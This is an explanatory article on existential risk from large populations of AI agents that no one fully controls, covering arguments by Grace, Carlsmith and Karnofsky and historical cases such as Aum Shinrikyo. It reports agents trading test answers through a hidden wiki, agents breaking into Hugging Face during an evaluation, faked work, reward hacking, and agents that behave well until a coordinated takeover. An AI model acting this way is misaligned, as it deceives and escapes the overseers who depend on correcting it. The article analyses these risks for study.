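# Existential risk from many capable AI agents that no one fully controls

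## What it means for a population of agents to be under no one's full control

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. Early writers mostly worried about a single system that surpasses its makers. A newer worry is about large numbers of systems. People now run millions of AI programs that act on their own. Many companies and private users own these programs, and no person or institution is in charge of them all. Specialists disagree about whether such a population could end human control of the future. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "agent" and "control" each have several meanings.

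### Agents and populations

An agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal over many actions. One example is a program that is told to find out why a website is slow, and then spends two hours reading files, running tests and changing code. A chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next is not an agent. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes how these agents work as a loop. The model plans a step. Surrounding software, called a harness, turns the plan into an action such as running a command, then passes the outcome back to the model, which plans again. The agent can therefore drop an approach that fails and try another. Chess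 engines and self-driving cars run on similar loops, but each does one kind of thing, whereas an agent built on a language model can attempt a very wide range of tasks. Reid and colleagues caution that when they say an agent "plans", they mean that its output resembles what a planning person would produce, whatever goes on inside it.

A population of agents is many agents running at once, whether copies of one model or different models, with one owner or many. A company can start a thousand copies from one specification. Each copy is a separate agent with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done, so one may be booking flights while another repairs software. Copies can still have a shared disposition, which is a tendency to err or act alike because they run the same or similar models. Agents don't need to form a team or even exchange messages to be a population, and they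 can affect each other without doing either, for example by editing the same calendar.

An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. This can happen without malice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had given the agent a bad goal, but it had learned to go to that spot instead of collecting the coin.

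Takeover means AI agents gaining power over people that people cannot reverse. Existential catastrophe could also come through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any seizure of power. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. They say active loss requires systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the access to do it. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but met none of the other requirements, so misalignment alone is not enough for active loss of control.

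### Four parts of control

Someone fully controls an agent if they can foresee what it will do, direct it towards goals they choose, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it. Someone who can do only some of these things has partial control.

The owner of a small firm who hires a bookkeeper can direct him by telling him which accounts to keep, correct him by reviewing the ledgers and sending back mistakes, and stop him by dismissing him. She cannot foresee every entry he will make, and if she could, she would have little need to hire him. Her control also changes with circumstances. If she goes away for a month, her corrections arrive late. If only he knows the bank passwords, dismissing him may not stop a payment the next day. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. Firms operate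 with this problem for decades, mostly without disaster.

These same parts of control can fail separately in an AI agent. Reid and colleagues give an invented case in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company had directed its agent and could have shut it down, but an ordinary software mistake kept the correction from taking effect. Because the other side already has a deal, the company must now go through the marketplace's dispute process.

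Published definitions of loss of control tend to focus on different aspects of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets the threshold where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Bengio and colleagues set it much higher, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An erratic agent that anyone can unplug would meet the first definition but not the second. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces part of the confusion to older work on AI safety, which treated control as all or nothing, whereas later writers held that it can be lost gradually through drift and dependence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control from deviations, which are fairly easy to contain, through bounded loss, which is severe and hard but still possible to contain, to strict loss, which is permanent and includes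 extinction.

Owners choose some of these degrees themselves. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A fall this steep in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it does suggest that firms can take autonomy back as well as grant it.

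Being under no one's full control is a weak condition that even human bookkeepers meet. Any danger depends on which parts of control are missing, for how many agents at once, and whether people could regain that control.

### Three ways of lacking a controller

A population of agents can be under no one's full control even if each agent has an owner who manages it reasonably well. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. At one end, a single organisation runs every agent and can change any of them. In the middle, several organisations accept a joint set of rules. At the other end, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority, and a firm that sees everything its own agents do may still not see the larger pattern they belong to. One of the study's hypothetical cases is a shared pool of reputation scores, which agents consult before dealing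 with one another. The scores come from the agents' own reports, so agents could inflate them or collude to skew them, and no operator would be responsible for the result.

Control can also fail because owners cannot reliably direct their own agents, even when one company owns the whole population and every account is in its name. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation that the independent evaluator METR later investigated.

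Agents may also run where no owner can stop them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, cites small live experiments with agents that hold their own digital money and pay for their own computing on networks that no single party can switch off. An agent that copied itself onto other people's machines would be more serious. In May 2026, a security expert cited in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no language model that had done this outside a test. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the strongest models were too large to spread unnoticed, but that depends on file sizes and network monitoring, which could both change.

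In December 2026 nobody governs the agent population as a whole, and owners can usually but not reliably direct their own agents. As far as the public record shows, agents that nobody can stop exist only as small experiments. Nobody has a proper count of the population, and the UK AI Security Institute found little public data on where agents work. The best figures come from single products. Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and 20 million by late August, according to Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. If that share held in August, about two million people were doing so on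 Codex alone. Business use is growing unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller ones had not grown from 22%. Most company agents write code, do research or handle routine queries under tight rules, and in mid-2026 Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across its business functions. Private users of less restricted agents such as OpenClaw, which typically runs on a person's own computer, have no compliance department to consult.

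Some larger published figures measure something else. Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, reports the internet company Cloudflare's estimate that automated programs make 57.5% of web requests. Many of these programs are simple scripts that make no choices, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that security firms disagree on how to measure the shift from human to automated traffic. The market-research firm IDC's (2025) forecast of more than a billion active agents a day in 2029 is a guess about demand.

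### One dominant system, or many agents

In the classic scenario, a single AI system with one set of goals is dominant. It has no rival of similar strength and needs no allies. If its goals conflict with human interests, the outcome depends on whether people can still correct or stop it.

No single switch turns off a whole population of agents, which adds to the risk. But agents with different goals and owners may obstruct one another, and people can set some of them to watch the rest, both of which could reduce it. To take power together, the agents would have to form a coalition, and coalitions are often hard to build and hold together. Agents can also cause harm without any of them intending to. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced system sets out to undermine people, from accidental loss of control. Its accidental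 cases include agents that interact too fast for anyone to step in and agents whose automated competition for resources drains an energy grid or a financial market. Such accidents call for something like a circuit breaker, whereas a system that resists requires a response that can escalate.

The number of agents matters less than how much they differ, because the distinction between many agents and a single system is less clear when the agents are copies of one model. Ten thousand copies with the same disposition might all respond to a situation in the same way without communicating, and from the outside that could look much like a single system acting.

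### The puzzle of human agents

People are capable agents too, and nobody can foresee or fully direct what eight billion of them will do. Some have had terrible goals, yet humanity is still here. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes a version of this objection. One argument in the paper is that competent agents with goals at odds with human welfare will end up controlling the future. The paper lists the objection that this seems to apply equally to human groups such as corporations. Anyone who finds the argument convincing for AI needs to explain why AI agents would be more dangerous than the agents people already live among.

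Reid and colleagues suggest some possible reasons why agents are hard to control, though they write about managing organisations, not extinction. Agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread before a person can intervene. A flaw in a specification recurs in every instance, unlike in a workforce of people who think independently. Dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent whose identity may last only a few hours. Messages between agents can also drift into forms that people cannot read.

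Other differences favour the people in charge. Developers can come close to reading everything a model writes, testing it with a thousand staged temptations before deployment, and retraining it overnight, which no employer could do with a bookkeeper. Agents also depend on machines and electricity that people maintain. Axios' *The bot population bomb* reported in February 2026 that agents could do little in the physical world, but that online marketplaces had begun to let them hire people for physical tasks. Agents' dependence on people limits them while it lasts, but the ability to pay people loosens that limit.

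It is hard to settle whether the dangerous differences outweigh the reassuring ones by listing them, but five kinds of evidence bear on the question. The record of mass killers, conquerors and dictators can show whether dangerous people have been held back by a lack of means, a lack of will, or the resistance of others. If the main restraint was one that AI agents would escape, past survival offers little reassurance. Companies and states are the nearest existing thing to agents with more than human abilities, and their behaviour indicates how far people can live with such agents and what it takes to keep them in check. The theory of collective action covers situations in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It also covers free-riding, which is enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. The theory can identify the conditions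 under which many agents would combine or would drag everyone into harm, but not how often those conditions occur. Experiments allow researchers to observe groups of AI agents directly, but only in small artificial worlds and with models that newer ones soon replace. The incidents of 2026 involved real systems and real targets, but they are few and came to light because someone noticed. They can establish that a behaviour happens, but not how common it is or how far more capable agents would carry it.

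## The argument that capable agents with the wrong goals would take control

The argument about competent agents that Grace and Young describe has four steps:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
3. Developers or competition will favour highly competent systems, which will gain the power to achieve their goals.
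4. AI systems will therefore control most of the future, and will steer it in ways that are bad for people in the long run.

People have already taken the first step, and the fourth is a conclusion drawn from the other three. The dispute is about whether the agents' goals will be bad and whether competence brings power.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had earlier set out a fuller version of the argument to list its gaps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It covers systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The first step is that any such system is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful to their owners and because training may produce them by accident. The second is that their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad for people as an empty universe. The third is that a set of such systems, most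 of them with bad goals, could together take control of the future. This could happen suddenly, if a system destroyed humanity through extraordinary inventions or scheming, perhaps after improving itself many times. It could also happen gradually, if greater intelligence brought AI systems more money and influence than people get on average.

### One agent or many

A single agent with a bad goal could take over suddenly if it could beat everyone else, including all the other agents. A gradual takeover would require many more such agents, because together they would have to end up with more power than people and well-behaved agents combined. This is why Grace's third part is about most systems. One misaligned agent of roughly human ability that quietly saved its earnings for fifty years would have little more power than a rich person.

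Goals are also harder to control when there are many agents. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page written mainly by Grace, covers this problem. Even if developers could give an agent any goal they liked, different developers would choose different goals. The agents that earned the most or spread most easily would then become the most common, and they might not be the safe ones.

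The risk depends heavily on whether one bad agent is enough to take control. As an invented example, suppose a hundred developers each have a 1% chance of releasing agents with dangerous goals, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is frightening if a single agent can take over, but not if takeover requires most of the agents, because on average only one developer in a hundred would have gone wrong. Now suppose instead that all hundred use the same training method and so succeed or fail together. The chance of any failure falls to 1%, but a failure would involve every agent.

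The argument on the wiki page assumes that nobody takes further special action against the risk, so people who accept it can still expect to avoid the outcome.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each premise of a similar argument. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

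| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that collectively do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
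| 5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six separate figures.

Either a single dominant system or a large number of agents that each seized a little power could satisfy all six premises, because the premises use the words "collectively" and "in aggregate". People would have a chance to respond at the fifth premise, since a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of losing control of the future. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first, and thought they might provoke product recalls, new laws or even global bans. His precedent was nuclear power, which countries including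 the United States cut back after well-known accidents.

The exact number deserves little weight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. But a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so their product is a minimum.

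The breakdown is now more useful than the total, because readers can update each premise separately. Millions of people now use agents that plan, so the second premise looks much more likely than 80%. Anyone who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures gets a total of about 10%. The remaining disagreement is then about whether safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and whether people would correct the failures in time.

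### The argument from numbers

Agents could gain power by being far more capable than people or by being very numerous. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call these supercapability and supernumerosity in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk. Older writing was mostly about supercapability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that agents could gain power through numbers.

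Karnofsky's argument relies on the fact that developing a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training the first system able to do any remote worker's job would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If the developer reused its training computers, it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and the argument doesn't require any copy to be cleverer than a skilled person. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on the computers they already had.

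Karnofsky assumed, for the sake of argument, that the agents coordinate and try to overthrow humanity. The essay is therefore about whether they could win, and gives no reason to think they would try. To explain why people would not simply switch the servers off, he suggested that agents might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or fake useful work while using a company's machines for something else. He called these scenarios speculative, and they are less solid than his arithmetic because they depend on a great many people failing to notice or to act.

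Recent estimates of the possible population are not far from Karnofsky's. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of the research group's findings, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. These are upper limits for all owners' hardware combined, and much of that hardware will be doing other things. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the company could deploy tens of millions, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time. Karnofsky's copies could do everything a remote worker does, so the two counts are not quite comparable.

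Agents that work faster than people can do the work of a much larger human workforce. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of its AI at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Suppose, more modestly, that a company runs a million agents, each working about as well as a person and ten times as fast. Together they do the work of ten million people. If 99% of that work serves the company and 1% serves the agents' own ends, the 1% equals the work of 100,000 people, which is the figure Grace gives for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. To the company, the agents would still look like an unusually diligent workforce.

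However, it is easy to read too much into this example. An agent that diverts 1% of its time diverts only 36 seconds in each hour, and if the agents have different goals, they would not be spending that time on one shared project. Most of the people in the Manhattan Project built and ran industrial plants, which agents without bodies cannot do unless they hire people. Research is also hard to divide. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same thing have made only one discovery. Copies of one model seem especially likely to repeat each other's work. The 1% figure is also made up, and it could be a thousand times too high for today's agents, or too low for later ones.

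Grace treats the quantity of AI labour as an open question of fact. She thinks a set of AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann could probably not take over the world, while a set as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The risk depends on how much work the agents do in total, what share of it serves their own goals, and what share of that goes into gaining power. In 2022 she described a reassuring possibility in which AI did only a tiny part of the world's thinking at first and took several decades to do most of it. That now looks less likely. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that pays for a million agents this year would pay for thirteen million equally good ones next year. The total amount of work agents can do is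 therefore much less of a limit than it was, but nobody knows how much of it would serve their own goals or go into gaining power.

### Does power come from intelligence?

The argument also assumes that cleverer agents end up with more power. Grace thinks this misreads human history. She argues that people dominate the planet because they pool what they learn, and that any one mind adds very little to the pool. The Manhattan Project, for example, took years even with von Neumann working on it. She compares a Stone Age genius, who may spend the day fetching water, with an ordinary American today, who can have drinks from other continents delivered. On this view, an agent twice as clever as any human would get a somewhat larger share of what everyone can already buy, not technology twice as good.

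This is a good objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman agent could outdo the whole of society, but it is much weaker against a population of agents, which can itself be a society. Carlsmith notes that artificial agents can form groups and build on technology as people do, and Grace's own guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Epoch AI's upper estimate, which is about the size of the American workforce, weakens the objection further.

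The growth in the number of agents does not rebut another part of Grace's argument, that much of a person's power comes from what other people allow, such as holding a job, owning property, signing contracts and voting. Agents have few of these permissions, and their wages go to their owners. Grace says intelligence alone gives surprisingly little power even to humans, who do have these permissions. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and members of Mensa, the high-IQ society, do not run the world. She adds that elephants do not rule gnats, although gnats are far more numerous.

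An agent could get around missing permissions by acting through people who have them. Bales and colleagues also expect people to hand over some power willingly, because capable systems are useful. Their example is armies letting AI control drones. So missing permissions are a real barrier, but people can grant them and have commercial and military reasons to do so.

### People with AI tools

People can use AI tools of their own when they compete with AI agents. Grace wrote in 2022 that an art-making agent would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist in 2022, who had image generators. If people keep getting tools as good as the agents, the gap in ability may never become large. In contests, advances may cancel out because both sides have them, as when a brilliant AI prosecutor faces a brilliant AI defence lawyer.

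The usual reply is that the person slows things down, because an agent can use the same tools without waiting for anyone to read the output and decide what to do next. Grace accepts that this matters for brief, fast tasks, but she thinks the delay hardly matters for a big decision, just as someone buying a house has time to find a calculator. This seems right when decisions come one at a time, but less so when a thousand arrive together.

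People can still contribute things at work that the best public models cannot. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for an employee. The test covered only one organisation's work and one month's models, but it was closer to a real job than most benchmarks are.

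The objection is weaker now that many AI tools are agents. Grace's examples in 2022 were programs that produced a picture or a text and then stopped. Someone who keeps up today by running ten agents is relying on the same kind of system she needs to keep in check. She may be as well placed as Grace suggests if her agents are loyal, but having more of them does not help if they share a disposition with the agents she is worried about. Karnofsky similarly argued that a balance of power between companies protects people only if the agents on different sides do not work together.

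### Trust

Employers have little insight into an AI system's values, and Grace expects such systems to lose a lot of work as a result. Where trust matters and a mix of people and simpler software can do the job nearly as well, the job should often go to them. Distrust could slow a gradual takeover even if not every employer shared it.

Carlsmith answers that the least careful developers and users will deploy doubtful systems first, and that competition will then pressure others to follow. The evidence from 2026 partly supports him. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Distrust has therefore not kept agents out of ordinary jobs. But letting an agent draft a report is much less risky than giving it the company's bank account, and the fall in Plumb's survey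 suggests that firms sometimes pull back when more is at stake.

A more serious weakness in the objection is that people withdraw trust only after something goes wrong. Carlsmith describes agents with long-term goals that behave well for years after deployment, because seizing power early would risk detection and correction. People would catch careless agents but miss the patient ones that matter here. A good record would therefore be weaker evidence about an agent's goals than about a person's, unless developers could check the agent's goals another way.

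### Is takeover worth the cost?

One of Grace's two doubts about the agents' goals is whether they would be as bad as the argument supposes. Human values already differ, and an agent trained on human examples might end up with goals within the human range. AI systems learned to draw convincing faces without anyone listing the parts of a face, and they very rarely leave a part out. Perhaps they can learn values in the same way. Goals outside the human range might also be tolerable if incentives kept the agent from acting harmfully, as they do for most people with bad intentions.

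The reply to Grace is that errors in training are often large. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to win a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and made no attempt to finish the race. This was a toy example, and anyone watching could see the failure. Grace's optimism is more plausible for agents whose mistakes people can see and train away than for agents that have learned to look good to the people judging them.

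Grace also suggests that even an agent with bad goals might have no use for a takeover. Conquering the universe would in principle help her find good romance, for example, but it would take far too much effort. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend that time gathering resources to play better. An agent told to increase Amazon's market share might send people too many parcels but never find that killing them was its best strategy.

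Those who disagree appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as getting resources and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues report that philosophers who examined these aims one by one reached mixed conclusions. They add that the relevant goals are the ones agents will actually have, which may be nothing like goals in general. Grace grants that takeover is probably easier for AI than for her, but asks whether it is so much easier that a plan that would be laughable for her becomes the obvious one for AI.

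Whether an agent would gain from attempting a takeover depends partly on how much it can achieve by working within the rules. Suppose it can achieve 90% of what it wants that way, while a successful takeover would give it 100% and a failed one would get it shut down with nothing. Takeover is then worth trying only if the chance of success is above 90%. If working within the rules would achieve only 10% of what it wants, any chance above 10% is enough. An agent with modest goals that people are happy to satisfy is therefore much safer than one with boundless goals.

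The capabilities of 2026 have weakened this objection less than any of Grace's others. More capable agents are more likely to succeed, but their capability does not show how much they want or how long they would wait for it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, which suggests that a narrow task can be enough motive for a serious intrusion when the intrusion takes little effort. That motive is still very far from a motive for ruling the world.

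When there are many agents, the chance of success also depends on how many would join in. An agent that would never act alone might act if it expected a million copies to do the same. Karnofsky compares this with revolutions, where people who have put up with a government for years start fighting soon after they see that they could win together. So if the agents were able to act together, they might all behave well for a long time and then suddenly stop.

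## The record of individuals and small groups able to cause mass death

A few individuals and small groups have tried to kill large numbers of strangers, but none has come close to endangering humanity. They may have lacked the means, there may have been too few of them, or other people may have stopped them in time. The explanation matters because some of these limits might not apply to AI agents.

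### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces the last of these changes to the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

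The cult had ample people and money. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) puts its peak following at more than 10,000 in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets. Asahara recruited doctors and scientists from Japan's best universities, and the head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology.

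Even so, all of the cult's biological attacks failed. In the early 1990s members sprayed tonnes of liquid around Tokyo, hoping it was deadly, near targets including the parliament, the Imperial Palace and an airport. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who exposed themselves by accident. Bleek's best guess is that the cult never obtained a dangerous organism, and he expects it would have failed at later stages of the work anyway. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who led a study of the cult, said that such work takes a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

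The cult did kill with sarin, a nerve agent, including eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush, killing 13 people and making more than 6,000 ill. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. ABC News counts 27 deaths from all of the cult's attacks, a toll that, though terrible, was small compared with the cult's aim of starting Armageddon.

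*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded that killing many people with biological weapons is probably much harder than many had claimed. Bleek is less reassured because he thinks the cult's own bungling explains much of the failure, and a more careful group might avoid its mistakes. The cult also kept trying for years, partly because nobody noticed. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings and police collected samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack. Police had set the programme back in 1990 without knowing it existed. They arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities.

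Only about a dozen people, all from Asahara's inner circle, carried out the attacks. Asahara needed many other members' labour, for example to staff production sites, but he needed very few people to knowingly agree to the attacks. Bleek thinks many of the ordinary members who helped did not know what they were helping with. Asahara apparently never asked the other tens of thousands of members to take part, so their lack of involvement doesn't show that they would have refused.

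### An insider and two officers

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American media offices and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, so the case was never tested in court. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from, though the Associated Press (2011) reported that the reviewing panel found it consistent with the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, one man used the training and access from his laboratory job to kill people with anthrax, which Aum had failed to do with millions of dollars.

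Individuals have also helped prevent far greater harm. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, reportedly wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so, although he could not be certain. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

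Both stories are easy to exaggerate. Witnesses disagree about what happened on B-59, and Petrov's superiors would have decided how to respond. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that scholars still dispute how close the Cold War came to catastrophe. But in both cases someone had a plausible but mistaken reason to think an attack was under way, and his own doubt or someone else's helped keep the mistake from spreading.

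### Who would destroy the world?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to weapons and too little to the people who might use them. Because a catastrophe needs both, a world full of doomsday weapons and peaceful people could be safer than a world with one such weapon and many violent people.

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a button that would kill everyone and asks who would press it on purpose. Such a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Most terrorists and governments don't meet both conditions, because they want to change the world and then live in it. Torres' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Even Aum would not have met both conditions, since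 Asahara promised his followers that they would survive.

Torres does find some people who might press a button that would kill everyone, including believers who think the world must end to be saved, environmental extremists who see human extinction as the way to save nature, and people who conclude that the surest way to end suffering is to end life. Others are murderous and ready to die. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, and if their largest bombs had worked, all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died. Torres thinks the pair would have pressed the button. That is a guess, because people who hate their school may not hate everyone alive, but one person willing to press the button would be enough to cause extinction.

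Torres' *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) later distinguished people who want to cause extinction from those who want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, or set off an apocalyptic war. Aum fits the last group best. The distinction matters for counting dangerous people, because someone who would never choose extinction might still start a war that goes further than they intended.

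Accidents could be a bigger danger than malice. Suppose 500 people, in a world of ten billion, have a doomsday button, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that nobody presses it in a given decade is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. Torres points out that good character does not seem to make people less prone to accidents, so this problem would remain even if everyone were good.

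### If mass destruction became easy

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless humanity first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. His threshold for devastation is well short of extinction. It is the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half for over a decade.

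Bostrom's main example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody knew in advance that physics would make bombs difficult to build. If bombs had been easy to make, the danger would have come from a small "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. That figure is a guess, but even a hundredth of it would be 80 people, each perhaps able to destroy a city.

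Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each doubling equally likely. That range contains about 13 doublings. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. That is a single doubling, so halving removes about a thirteenth of the risk, or 7.5%.

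Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction, and worries about relying too much on government to prevent it. On biology, Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that cheaper tools could make the pool of people who might include a would-be mass killer thousands or millions of times larger. The pool may well grow that much, but risk would grow in proportion only if newcomers were as likely to succeed as the existing experts. Aum had trained scientists and still failed, so most newcomers probably would too. Ord's warning would be much stronger if technology supplied the missing skill as well as the equipment.

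### Mistakes by well-meaning people

People who want only to help can also do great harm when each of them is free to act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group whose members care only about the common good, but any of whom can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one member who underestimates the harm is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

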